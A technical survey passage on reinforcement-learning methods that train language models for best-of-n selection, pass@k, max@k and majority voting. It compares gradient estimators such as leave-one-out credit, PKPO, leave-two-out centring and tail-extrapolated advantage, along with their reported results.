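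The advantage disappeared at the smaller training budget of m = 16, where pass@32 on MATH was about 60% for BoN-RLB and BoN-RLB(P) and 58% for BoN-RL-S, no better than the untuned model's 60.0%. All three still beat STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers without weighting them and reached 55%. BoN-RL-S, the best of these methods at m = 32, was the worst of the three at m = 16. Chow and colleagues suspect that the growing imbalance between g⁺ and g⁻ made BoN-RLB unstable at the larger budget, and that approximation error hurt BoN-RL-S at the smaller one. Approximation error is an unlikely cause, at least at n = 32, because the table above shows that the approximate factor is nearly right on the prompts that matter.

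Supervised fine-tuning gave modest results. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions from Gemini 1.5 Flash made the 2-billion-parameter model significantly worse. BoN-SFT recovered this loss as its budget grew and was best at m = 32 on both measures, but Chow and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning because they wanted a substantial improvement over the untuned model.

The paper also compared BoN-RL-V with four simple distillation methods, each based on 16 samples per problem from the untuned model. These methods fine-tuned the model on the verifier's top choice, all the samples, samples redrawn in proportion to the verifier's scores, or the majority answer. All four improved best-of-n accuracy, but BoN-RL-V improved it more. None of the four uses the true answer to correct the verifier's choices, as BoN-RL-V does, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the objective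 from the effect of this extra information. It also left out BOND and BoNBoN, which are more careful distillation methods.

Training for selection takes considerably more compute than single-sample training. A run of 2,500 steps with 32 prompts each generated about 2.6 million responses at m = 32 samples per prompt, while standard reinforcement learning with one sample per prompt would need 80,000.

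### The missing KL penalty

Balashankar and colleagues object that leaving out the KL term allows a degenerate optimum and leaves the model's abilities unprotected. These two objections have different force in mathematics and code.

A degenerate optimum, where the policy always gives the same response, does little harm when answers are either right or wrong, because a user who wants the solution needs only one correct answer. In dialogue, that response is the one the reward model scores highest, and its score may well be too high.

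In pass@n training, the gradient from a prompt effectively disappears once the policy solves that prompt half the time, which preserves the policy's remaining responses. This protection is weaker with a learned verifier, because the gradient persists when the verifier scores a wrong response above a correct one.

Chow and colleagues included a KL penalty in their experiments, although their objective has none. The penalty kept the policy close to an anchor, a running average of the policy's own parameters updated at a rate of 0.01 per step. They lowered the penalty's coefficient from 1.0 to 0.075 over the 2,500 steps. Because the anchor follows the policy, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from its starting point. In an appendix, they sketch a version with a fixed baseline policy and acknowledge that minimizing its loss does not guarantee the optimum.

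Leaving out the KL term is not unusual in this field. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) also trains for mathematics with GRPO and no KL term by default.

The second complaint, about other abilities, remains unanswered. The held-out tests show that the gains carry over to unfamiliar mathematics problems, but not whether the tuned model still follows instructions or writes as well as before, and a penalty toward a moving anchor doesn't ensure that it does. This may not matter for a model that only solves problems. A developer tuning a general assistant this way would need either a penalty toward the original model, as in InfAlign, or tests of the abilities the training doesn't target.

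### Prompts that the model almost never solves

Training for best-of-n concentrates on prompts that the model solves occasionally, and does little for those it almost never solves. The factor n(1 − p)^(n−1) is largest for the hardest prompts, but it multiplies ∇p, which becomes very small when the model almost never succeeds. Raising the log-odds of success by a small amount δ changes p by p(1 − p)δ, and so changes pass@n by np(1 − p)^n δ. The multiplier np(1 − p)^n is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), which is 3% for n = 32. There it is about 12 times p(1 − p), the multiplier for standard training. At a success rate of 0.01%, it is only about a hundredth of its peak.

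Qu and colleagues tested such prompts by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. They compared GRPO with the pass@k gradient of Walder and Karkhanis, which they chose over Chow and colleagues' version because it is simpler to implement. Raising k consistently made the results worse. With the pass@k gradient, the model solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts and earned a lower average reward than with GRPO.

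Their first reason is that pass@k increases with the success rate on each prompt, so it offers no new signal when no sample succeeds. This problem applies to every method in this family, and it is widespread. On a common mathematics training set, the same model solved fewer than half of the problems in 32 attempts each. Their second reason is that the pass@k gradient gives wrong responses some credit, which narrows the gap in credit between right and wrong responses where right ones are scarce. This reason depends on the estimator and on how the rewards are scaled, because the exact pass@k gradient on a nearly unsolved prompt is about k times the ordinary one. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that reweighting cannot replace finding a first success, but weaker evidence against the pass@k objective itself.

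One method changes which attempts the model makes by adding the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. It uses the shortest opening from which the model sometimes succeeds, and trains the model on the problems both with and without this help. This did better than standard training on the hard problems. On the 2025 AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, the tuned model reached up to 58% on single attempts and 83% on pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% for the untuned model.

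*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more favorable case in a text maze, where the starting policy found a shortest path only 0.024% of the time. With an objective aimed at the upper tail of the rewards, the policy learned quickly once the training budget rose from 4 to 16 attempts, while GRPO and another method that maximizes the average reward gained little. Even with 16 attempts, a group would contain a shortest path only about 0.4% of the time at first. But the maze also has a reward separate from success, and the study measures the best reward among k attempts as well as pass@k. If that reward distinguishes better failures from worse ones, a policy trained to improve its best attempt can learn before its first success, which is impossible with a right-or-wrong reward.

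## Policy gradients for the value of a set of samples

Chow and colleagues built their gradient around one selection rule. A more general method starts from any function f that assigns a value to a whole set of k responses, and trains the policy to maximize

E[f(x, y₁, …, y_k)], with the k responses drawn independently from π.

The function f determines the training objective. If f is the average reward of the set, the objective is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. For max@k and pass@k, f is the highest reward in the set. If f picks the most common final answer among the k responses and returns its reward, the objective is the accuracy of majority voting. Tang, Zheng and colleagues at Meta derived a gradient that covers all these cases in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Later methods mostly refine this gradient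 for pass@k and max@k.

### The same credit for every response

The probability of drawing a particular set is the product of its k response probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum. The standard policy gradient multiplies the value of the set by the gradient of this logarithm:

f(y₁, …, y_k) · [∇log π(y₁) + … + ∇log π(y_k)].

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many sets approaches the true gradient. But it is very noisy, because every response in a set gets the same credit (the number that multiplies its ∇log π). For example, if four responses earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the objective is max@4, all four get a credit of 0.9, so the update reinforces the worst response as strongly as the best.

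*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem hitchhiking. The undeserved credit cancels out over many sets, but a training step uses only a few responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues note that the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to k, whereas the variance of an ordinary policy gradient averaged over k samples shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

### Leaving one response out

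To reduce the noise, Tang and colleagues subtract the value that the set would have had without the response:

A_i = f(all k responses) − f(all responses except y_i).

Subtracting the value of the other k − 1 responses leaves the average gradient unchanged for any f. That value is independent of y_i, and the average of ∇log π(y_i) over draws from the policy is zero because probabilities sum to one.

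For max@k, a response's credit is the group's best reward minus the best reward without that response. Only the best response can earn credit, which equals its reward minus the second-highest reward. In the group of four, the response with reward 0.9 gets a credit of 0.2 because the next-highest reward is 0.7, and the other three get zero.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the signal becomes very sparse. A response gets a credit of 1 if it is the only correct one in its group. If two or more are correct, each is redundant and none gets credit. At success rate p, a group of k responses therefore produces a signal with probability kp(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 8, this is 39% at a success rate of one in eight, 3% at 50%, and less than one in a million at 90%. On average, these rare updates add up to the n(1 − p)^(n−1) weighting of the previous section.

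The same formula also works when a learned verifier selects the response, if f is the true reward of the response the verifier ranks highest. If the verifier ranks a wrong answer first and a correct one second, removing the wrong answer raises f from 0 to 1, so the wrong answer gets a credit of −1. But Tang and colleagues set aside selection by auxiliary models, and the max@k methods below use one reward both to select a response and to score it.

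They also tried a second version, which subtracts the group's average credit from each response's credit. In the example the average is 0.05, so the best response gets 0.15 and the others get −0.05. They describe this version as biased because it maximizes the average value of the sets that leave one response out, rather than the k-sample objective. Each of those sets consists of k − 1 independent draws, so the gradient is unbiased for the (k − 1)-sample objective. A developer who wants to train for best-of-8 could therefore draw nine responses and use this version without bias.

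### Results on competitive programming and mathematics

Tang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct on 12,275 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests dataset. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and each earned 1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. The results on the CodeContests test set were:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
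|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 26.2% | 35.1% | 39.8% |
| Leave-one-out credit, k = 8 | 20.6% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 24.9% | 34.6% | 41.1% |
| PPO with leave-one-out credit | 21.2% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| PPO with leave-one-out credit minus the mean | 22.6% | 45.1% | 56.3% |

Training for the set lowered pass@1 by 2 to 6 points and raised pass@10 by 6.6 to 10.5 points. Ordinary training lowered pass@8 over time. The study gives no standard errors, but the set-level methods had higher pass@10 in every comparison on the CodeContests validation and test sets and on both splits of TACO, a separate programming benchmark. On TACO's hard split, leave-one-out credit raised pass@10 from 9.9% to 14.4% and left pass@1 almost unchanged.

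The gains in mathematics were smaller. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MATH at k = 4, the new gradient had a slight advantage in pass@4 on the training problems. On the test problems, ordinary training did well at pass@1 and pass@4 and tended to fall behind only at 16 and 64 samples. The 70-billion-parameter model already had a pass@4 of about 90% on the MATH training set, so most groups contained several correct answers and gave no signal. On HARP, a set of harder problems, the new gradient gave this model a significantly higher pass@4 than ordinary training did, but only on the training problems.

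### Averaging over subsets

The signal is sparse partly because k equals the number of responses drawn. Walder and Karkhanis separate the two in Pass@K Policy Optimization (PKPO). Their method draws n responses, treats every subset of k as a group of its own, and averages the leave-one-out credits:

s_i = (1/C(n, k)) · Σ [best reward in I − best reward in I without y_i].

The sum runs over all subsets I of size k that contain y_i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Sixteen responses have 12,870 subsets of size eight, but sorting the rewards first lets us compute the sum without listing the subsets, in a number of steps that grows as k + n log n. The estimate is unbiased for any k up to n, and it needs no more responses than ordinary group-based training.

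In the group of four with k = 2, there are six pairs. The response with reward 0.9 beats its three possible partners by 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, so its credit is 1.7/6, or 0.28. The response with reward 0.7 gets 0.18, whereas the leave-one-out method on the full group gave it nothing. For right-or-wrong rewards with n = 16, correct responses stop getting credit once ten of the sixteen are correct if k = 8, or once two are correct if k = 16.

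PKPO's basic form gives wrong responses some credit, as the previous section described. The version in the formula above, which Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments, gives them none.

Zhang and colleagues reached their method by another route, starting from the probability that a given response is the best of k. If c of the n responses are correct, each correct one gets the credit

(k/n) · C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1),

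and wrong ones get nothing. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k − 1 companions that contain no correct response, an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^(k−1). This is exactly PKPO's credit for right-or-wrong rewards. Cancelling the binomial terms shows that the two max@k formulas are also identical. Zhang and colleagues claim that theirs is unbiased only under mild approximations, because they neglect ties in the main derivation, but the match with PKPO shows that it needs no approximation.

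Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with n = 16 and several values of k. They used MATH for mathematics, MBPP for code (tested on HumanEval), and the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The table shows pass@1 and then pass@16 on held-out tasks. The last column is the leave-one-out method of Tang and colleagues with k = 16, which targets pass@16 directly.

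| Model and test | Ordinary training | PKPO, k = 8 | Leave-one-out, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2%, 42.6% | 20.7%, 48.4% | 19.5%, 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2%, 56.8% | 48.6%, 61.9% | 48.2%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, HumanEval | 37.7%, 61.0% | 35.8%, 71.9% | 34.4%, 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.4%, 72.8% | 63.6%, 79.3% | 62.8%, 75.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0%, 8.2% | 26.7%, 44.5% | 6.0%, 10.2% |
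| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3%, 8.0% | 29.7%, 43.1% | 8.0%, 18.0% |

PKPO with k = 8 beat the leave-one-out method at pass@16, even though the leave-one-out method was trained for pass@16. The likely reason is the leave-one-out method's higher variance, because sixteen responses contain only one subset of sixteen. On MATH and HumanEval, the best result at 2, 4 and 8 attempts always came from the model trained for that number of attempts.

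The standard errors on MATH and HumanEval are between 0.5 and 1 point over three runs, and some of the results are visibly noisy. Each further attempt should add less than the one before, but after ordinary training, Llama's second attempt on HumanEval added 0.07 points and its third and fourth together added 1.8. Differences of about a point between neighboring values of k therefore mean little, but the gains of 5 to 11 points at pass@16 are much larger than the noise.

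PKPO lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points on MATH and HumanEval. Training for pass@k favors hard prompts, and *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that its gradient, averaged over prompts, need not point in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient. An update that helps on the hard prompts can hurt on others. Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, which raised pass@k at every k above 1 without lowering pass@1.

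On ARC-AGI-1, PKPO improved pass@1 itself from 2.0% to 26.7% for Gemma. Ordinary training found a correct solution to 12% of the training tasks at any point, compared with 84% for PKPO, which Walder and Karkhanis attribute to better exploration. Qu and colleagues got the opposite result on mathematics problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. The starting success rate could account for the difference. Ordinary training solved some ARC tasks, so PKPO had early successes to build on.

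Zhang and colleagues report their results only as graphs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and later the 7-billion-parameter version, on competition mathematics and tested on five benchmarks. Their method beat the hitchhiking estimator, which got worse as k grew, on every benchmark. But the hitchhiking estimator is a weak baseline, because anyone who had read Tang and colleagues would use a different one. Their test of n, the number of responses per prompt, is more useful. At k = 4, accuracy generally rose as n went from 4 to 32. They recommend setting n to at least 2k during training.

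### Graded rewards and reused samples

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, applied max@k to programming, where the reward can be the fraction of tests a program passes. They first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on CodeContests. With the fraction of tests passed as the reward, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. When only programs that passed every test were rewarded, pass@1 fell to 9.2% and pass@128 to 22.7%.

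They conclude that graded rewards are crucial. That seems too strong as a general rule, because Tang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model improved its pass@8 on the same dataset with all-or-nothing rewards. A smaller model may have more need of the denser signal that graded rewards provide.

The credit for a response is k/n times the average best reward over all k-subsets that contain it. This is PKPO's basic form, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

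Bagirov and colleagues introduce a correction for reused samples. GRPO and PPO usually make several updates from one batch of responses, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly older policy. An exact correction would multiply the value of each subset by the ratio of new to old policy probability for each of its k members. The number of subsets makes this exponentially hard to compute. Bagirov and colleagues assume that the ratios stay close to 1 and keep only the first-order terms, which makes the calculation practical but approximate. They report gains in max@k of up to 3.7 points over their baselines.

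### Leaving two responses out

PKPO's credits are never negative, so even a mediocre response gets a small push upward, and its probability falls only when other responses get a stronger push. Because a training step samples few of the possible responses, it pushes the policy toward whichever ones it drew.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual remedy is to subtract the average reward of the other responses. Subtracting the average credit of the others from a max@k credit introduces a bias, because the credit of y_j depends on the rewards it had to beat, and y_i's reward is one of them. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, solve this by leaving out two responses. For each other response y_j, they compute its credit as if y_i had never been drawn, and then subtract the average of these credits from y_i's own. The result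 simplifies to

(k/n) · (u_i − v_i),

where u_i is the average best reward over the k-subsets that contain y_i, and v_i is the average over those that do not. The credits sum to exactly zero in every group, and the estimate remains unbiased. It requires k to be at most n − 1 and takes a number of steps proportional to n².

The table compares the credits for the group of four. The rows for k = 2 treat the four responses as n = 4.

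| Method | Objective | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.7 | Reward 0.2 | Reward 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, leave-one-out mean | average | 0.142 | 0.075 | −0.092 | −0.125 |
| Hitchhiking estimator | max@4 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Leave-one-out | max@4 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out minus the mean | max@3 | 0.150 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| PKPO and RSPO | max@2 | 0.283 | 0.183 | 0.017 | 0 |
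| Best of N Worlds, minus the mean | max@2 | 0.092 | 0.025 | −0.058 | −0.058 |
| Leave-two-out | max@2 | 0.183 | 0.050 | −0.117 | −0.117 |

The credits of Bagirov and colleagues are half of the leave-two-out credits. Takashiro and colleagues prove that the two are always proportional, by the factor (n − k)/n, and GRPO removes any such factor when it divides by the standard deviation. The fourth row is also the leave-two-out credit, for k = 3. So the centred methods update in the same direction, and the main choice is whether to centre.

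Zhang and colleagues argue that non-negative credits make training more stable, because a response's log-probability has no lower limit and pushing it down can make the gradient explode. Takashiro and colleagues argue instead that always-positive credits add variance and may steer the policy toward inferior responses.

The available experiments favour centring. Takashiro and colleagues compared the centred and uncentred credits by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2. Centring reduced an approximate measure of gradient variance by about 77% for the Llama model, averaged over three runs. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the centred method's pass@256 was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for Llama and 5.2% higher for Qwen. GRPO was competitive with the centred method at small k but fell behind at moderate and large k. In the CodeContests table above, subtracting the mean raised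 pass@100 from 51.0% to 56.3% with PPO but made no difference with the plain policy gradient, so the benefit may depend on the rest of the training algorithm.

### Majority voting

Majority voting selects an answer without a verifier. The system draws k responses, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one, breaking ties at random. This works only when answers are short enough to compare, as in most mathematics problems, so it can't select among essays.

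Training for voting uses the same leave-one-out formula, with f equal to the reward of the winning answer. Removing one response changes the result only if the vote is close. If three of five responses give the correct answer and the other two agree on a wrong one, removing a correct response produces a tie. The correct answer wins the tie half the time, so each of the three correct responses gets an average credit of 0.5. If the wrong answer leads three to two, each of the three responses that gave it gets −0.5. When the vote is four to one, no response gets any credit.

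Voting therefore requires something different from the policy than pass@k does. On a problem with only two plausible answers, a policy with a success rate p of 30% has a pass@5 of 83%, but a vote among five samples is correct only 16% of the time. The gradient of pass@5 is 5(1 − p)⁴∇p, and the gradient of the vote's accuracy is 30p²(1 − p)²∇p.

| Factor multiplying ∇p, k = 5 | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success |
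|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@5 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.0005 |
| Majority vote of 5 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 0.24 |

Training for pass@5 concentrates on prompts that the model rarely solves, while training for the vote concentrates on those where the correct answer is close to winning. Training for the vote also penalizes a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, which pass@k doesn't penalize as long as one response is right. When wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can win with far less than half of the votes. As k grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, after which extra samples don't help.

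The evidence that this training works is weak. Tang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH for votes among four samples. This did slightly better than ordinary training on the training problems, in both single-sample and voting accuracy, but slightly worse on the test problems. The version that subtracts the mean was slightly better than ordinary training at larger KL divergences. With the 70-billion-parameter model on HARP, all three methods performed about equally.

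### The cost of learning as k grows

All the methods so far draw responses independently. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies a broader problem, in which an agent makes K attempts in sequence and can use the results of earlier attempts to plan the next. Each attempt takes H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions.

When only the best attempt counts, the best action can depend on the results of earlier attempts as well as the current state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it depends only on the current state, because expected rewards add up. Suppose an agent has two attempts, and can choose a safe action that earns 0.5 with probability 90% or a risky one that earns 1 with probability 25%. The best fixed plan is to try each action once, for an expected best reward of 0.5875. An agent that starts with the safe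 action, then takes the risky one if the first attempt succeeded and repeats the safe one if it failed, earns 0.6075 on average.

Poiani and colleagues prove that for any K of at least 2 there are problems where adapting earns 1.24 times as much as the best fixed plan, less a term that shrinks as 1/K, even if the fixed plan can use a different strategy for each attempt. The agent needs to remember only the current state, the best total so far and the running total of the current attempt. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems, but algorithms can get close in reasonable time.

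Learning also becomes more expensive. To find a policy within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ, any algorithm needs at least a constant times

K · S · A · H³ · log(1/δ) / ε²

samples in the worst case, which is K times the requirement for ordinary reinforcement learning. An algorithm in the same work matches this up to logarithmic factors when the problem's rules are the same at every step. The extra factor arises because small probabilities matter more when there are many attempts. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% adds one point to the expected result of a single attempt, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to 87%. A learner that cares about 100 attempts has to tell these two rates apart.

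Training a language model for pass@16 need not take 16 times as many responses, because the bound describes the hardest problems for a learner that has no prior knowledge and treats every state separately. A language model starts with useful knowledge and generalizes between prompts. Walder and Karkhanis used the same 16 responses per prompt for every k from 1 to 8 and still improved pass@k. But their estimator became noisier as k approached 16, so in practice a larger k also takes more responses per prompt to learn from reliably.

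## Training with fewer samples than deployment will draw

Training for best-of-n selection works best when it draws at least as many responses per prompt as deployment will, but for large n this takes too much compute. With 35,000 training prompts and 512 responses to each, one pass over the data requires about 18 million responses, compared with 560,000 at 16 responses each. A user may be willing to pay for 512 attempts at one hard problem, but training has to cover all the prompts, so the number of responses drawn per prompt in training, m, is often much smaller than n.

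### What a small group leaves out

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when there are fewer than k samples. This is because, if a response succeeds with probability p, the expected value of any quantity computed from m right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most m, whereas pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k.

Zhang and colleagues describe a biased estimate that replaces p with the fraction of correct responses in the group. It can be computed for any k, but its errors can be very large when k is much greater than m. Suppose k = 128, m = 16 and p = 1%. The correct weight for the prompt, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is about 36. If one response in the group is correct, the estimated success rate is 6.25% and the weight is only 0.035, so the rare success that is most useful for training has almost no effect. Estimating the rate from the other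 15 responses gives an average weight of about 110, about three times the correct value.

Graded rewards have a similar problem. If no responses tie, the best of 128 new responses outscores all 16 responses in the training group about 89% of the time. A trainer can therefore estimate the best-of-128 reward only by assuming something about the shape of the reward distribution.

### Extrapolating from the top quarter

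Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that the upper tail of a prompt's rewards follows a normal curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A normal curve has only two parameters, so a few high scores are enough to estimate it, and the curve then predicts the best score for any n. They use these predictions at inference to decide which partial responses to sample more. In *What should post-training optimize?*, the same researchers use them for training.

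For each prompt, the trainer scores m responses and takes the top quarter. It computes the lowest score in that quarter (the threshold t), the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The predicted best-of-n reward is

μ + cₙσ.

The constant cₙ depends only on n and on the choice of a quarter. It is about 2.7 for n = 128, 3.2 for n = 256 and 3.6 for n = 512. Differentiating the prediction gives a tail-shaped reward for each response in the top quarter, where r(y) is its score:

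(r(y) − t) + (cₙ/2σ) · [(r(y) − μ)² − (t − μ)²].

The first term comes from the tail's mean and the second from its spread. Responses below the threshold get zero, and the others get four times this value because they make up a quarter of the group.

For example, suppose the four highest of 16 scores are 9, 6, 5 and 4. Then t = 4, μ = 6 and σ = 1.87, and the predicted best-of-128 reward is 11.0, higher than any score in the group. The four responses receive credits of 34.4, −3.5, −4.6 and 0. The second and third credits are negative because a response in the middle of the tail narrows the estimated spread, which lowers the predicted maximum. The exact best-of-n gradient never gives a higher-scored response less credit than a lower-scored one.

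To stabilize training, the researchers set negative credits to zero and then subtract the group's average. They call the result Tail-Extrapolated Advantage, or TEA. With an exactly normal tail and a target of n = 128, only the top 6.7% of responses keep a positive credit before the subtraction, or about four in a group of 64. With the same group size and target, Ousherovitch and Tewari's rank weight puts 87% of the total weight on the single best response, which makes its updates noisier than TEA's.

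### Reducing the bias

Estimating the threshold, mean and spread from a small group biases the gradient. If the normal assumption holds, the gradient before negative credits are set to zero has bias of at most a constant times √(log n)/m and variance of at most a constant times (log n)/m. Both bounds grow slowly with n.

A trainer can cancel a bias proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of responses in a group, by combining estimates from groups of different sizes. If the full group's estimate has bias b/m, the estimate from half the group has bias 2b/m. Doubling the full-group estimate and subtracting the half-group estimate therefore removes the bias of this order. Prefix-TEA does this with the first 40, 48, 56 and 64 responses in a group of 64, using weights of about −1.83, −0.15, 1.04 and 1.94. In theory this reduces the bias to the order of √(log n)/m², and further corrections reduce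 it more. The variance is larger, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

In a simulation with a known normal tail and m = 256, Prefix-TEA had about 48 times the variance of TEA. Prefix-TEA had lower total error than TEA only when several thousand prompts contributed to each update. In the main language-model comparison, TEA scored higher than Prefix-TEA at every n.

### Is the upper tail really normal?

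Li and colleagues support the assumption with 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched a normal curve. For each of 500 instruction-following prompts, the later work plotted the rewards between the 80th and 99th percentiles against the same percentiles of a normal distribution. The median R² was 0.98, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line.

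This is a weak test, because two rising curves compared over a short range nearly always look linearly related. By the same measure, an exponential distribution, with its heavier tail, would score about 0.99, and a uniform distribution, with its hard upper limit, about 0.94. The range is also too narrow. With a quarter of the samples in use, the theory requires the whole top half of the distribution to be normal, but the best of 128 responses lies above the 99th percentile 72% of the time.

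The formula's predictions are wrong when the reward distribution doesn't have the shape it assumes. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, it predicts a best-of-128 reward of 1.07, which is above the maximum possible reward, when the true value is 0.99. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, it predicts 5.08 when the true value is 5.43. These errors are modest, and training needs only the direction of the gradient, so the method may still work despite them when the scores come from a reward model with no upper limit.

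Right-or-wrong rewards are a harder case, which the researchers leave to future work. At a success rate of 5%, the top quarter of the distribution has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4, so the predicted pass@128 is 1.28, which is impossible for a probability. The prompt then gets a weight of about 12, when the exact weight is 0.2. At a 1% success rate the error is tolerable, with a weight of 29 when the exact weight is 36. The method also works poorly when the reward is a program's speed. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes a task of rewriting slow programs to run faster, in which 74.4% of the starting model's attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. A group of 16 attempts contains no faster program 71% of the time, and the spread of its top quarter then can't be used to estimate how fast the best rewrite could be.

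### Nine methods in one training setup

*What should post-training optimize?* also gives a useful comparison of selection-aware methods, because they all used the same data, reward model, KL penalty and optimizer and differed only in how they turned a group's scores into credits. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 34,994 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset with m = 64, then drew 256 responses to each of 250 held-out prompts. The same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the responses in training and evaluation.

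| Credit rule | n = 1 | n = 16 | n = 128 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, mean subtracted only | −1.13 | 8.40 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| GRPO, normalized | 0.45 | 9.28 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 9.88 | 13.72 | 14.75 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.40 | 9.69 | 13.59 | 14.55 |
| Best response only, minus the group mean | −1.60 | 8.31 | 12.21 | 13.29 |
| Best response only, minus the runner-up | −1.45 | 8.55 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
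| Bagirov and colleagues, max@32 | −1.63 | 8.30 | 12.19 | 13.23 |
| Chow and colleagues' BoN-RL | −1.72 | 8.18 | 12.01 | 13.19 |
| Ousherovitch and Tewari's rank weight | −0.80 | 8.76 | 12.48 | 13.48 |

TEA has the highest score at every n, but much of its lead over plain GRPO is unrelated to selection. The lead is about the same across the whole curve, at 1.71 points for n = 1 and 1.57 for n = 128, whereas a method that improved only the tail would gain little at n = 1.

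Normalized GRPO, the usual form that divides by the standard deviation, optimizes the average reward. It achieves 62% of TEA's gain at n = 128. TEA leads it by 0.13 at n = 1 and by about 0.6 from n = 16 upward, which is the pattern a tail objective should produce. So roughly 0.6 points of TEA's 1.57-point gain could come from aiming at the tail.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison. The validation rule selected plain GRPO's checkpoint from step 100 of 450, but its final checkpoint did better on a larger set of 500 prompts. When every method is compared at step 450, TEA's lead over plain GRPO at n = 128 falls to 0.99, and normalization accounts for 42% of that lead. TEA's lead over normalized GRPO stays at 0.57.

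The researchers also asked a separate model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, to compare the selected responses in random order. At n = 128, it preferred TEA to plain GRPO on 152 of 250 prompts, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.1% of the time. It preferred TEA to normalized GRPO, the strongest baseline, on 136 of 250, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. This is therefore only weak independent evidence that TEA beats normalized GRPO, although TEA scored higher on 63% of the prompts under the reward model.

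The five selection-aware methods taken from earlier work all finished below normalized GRPO. Noise is part of the reason, since several of these methods learn from one response per group. The comparison is a particularly weak test of Chow and colleagues' method, because the implementation set the baseline b to zero instead of training a network to estimate it. Reward-model scores almost never tie, and without ties the normalizer Z is the same for every policy, so a wrong baseline does not bias the gradient here, but it does add a lot of noise. At m = 64, the cosine similarity between this method's gradient and a best-of-128 gradient computed from 512 stored responses per prompt was 0.14, compared with 0.76 for TEA.

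Still, a better-aligned gradient did not guarantee a better policy. Crediting the best response with its margin over the runner-up gave a gradient similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for plain GRPO, but the resulting policy scored only 0.36 points higher at n = 128.

Other settings offer better support for the tail explanation. With Qwen3-4B, TEA's lead over plain GRPO grew from 0.80 at n = 1 to 3.54 at n = 128. With Llama-3.1-8B it grew from 0.44 to 1.07, and on a set of helpfulness dialogues from 0.98 to 1.82. But with a different reward model, the lead was about the same at n = 1 and n = 128. The baseline in all of these comparisons was plain GRPO, so they do not show how much normalization alone would have helped.

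### Must the training n match the deployed n?

TEA was designed for m much smaller than n, and it did help there. At n = 512, it beat plain GRPO by 0.87 points when trained with m = 16, by 1.43 with m = 32 and by 1.52 with m = 64. The m = 32 model scored highest, at 15.95 against 15.71 for m = 64, which suggests that scores vary between runs by a few tenths of a point for reasons other than the method. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they do not include this variation.

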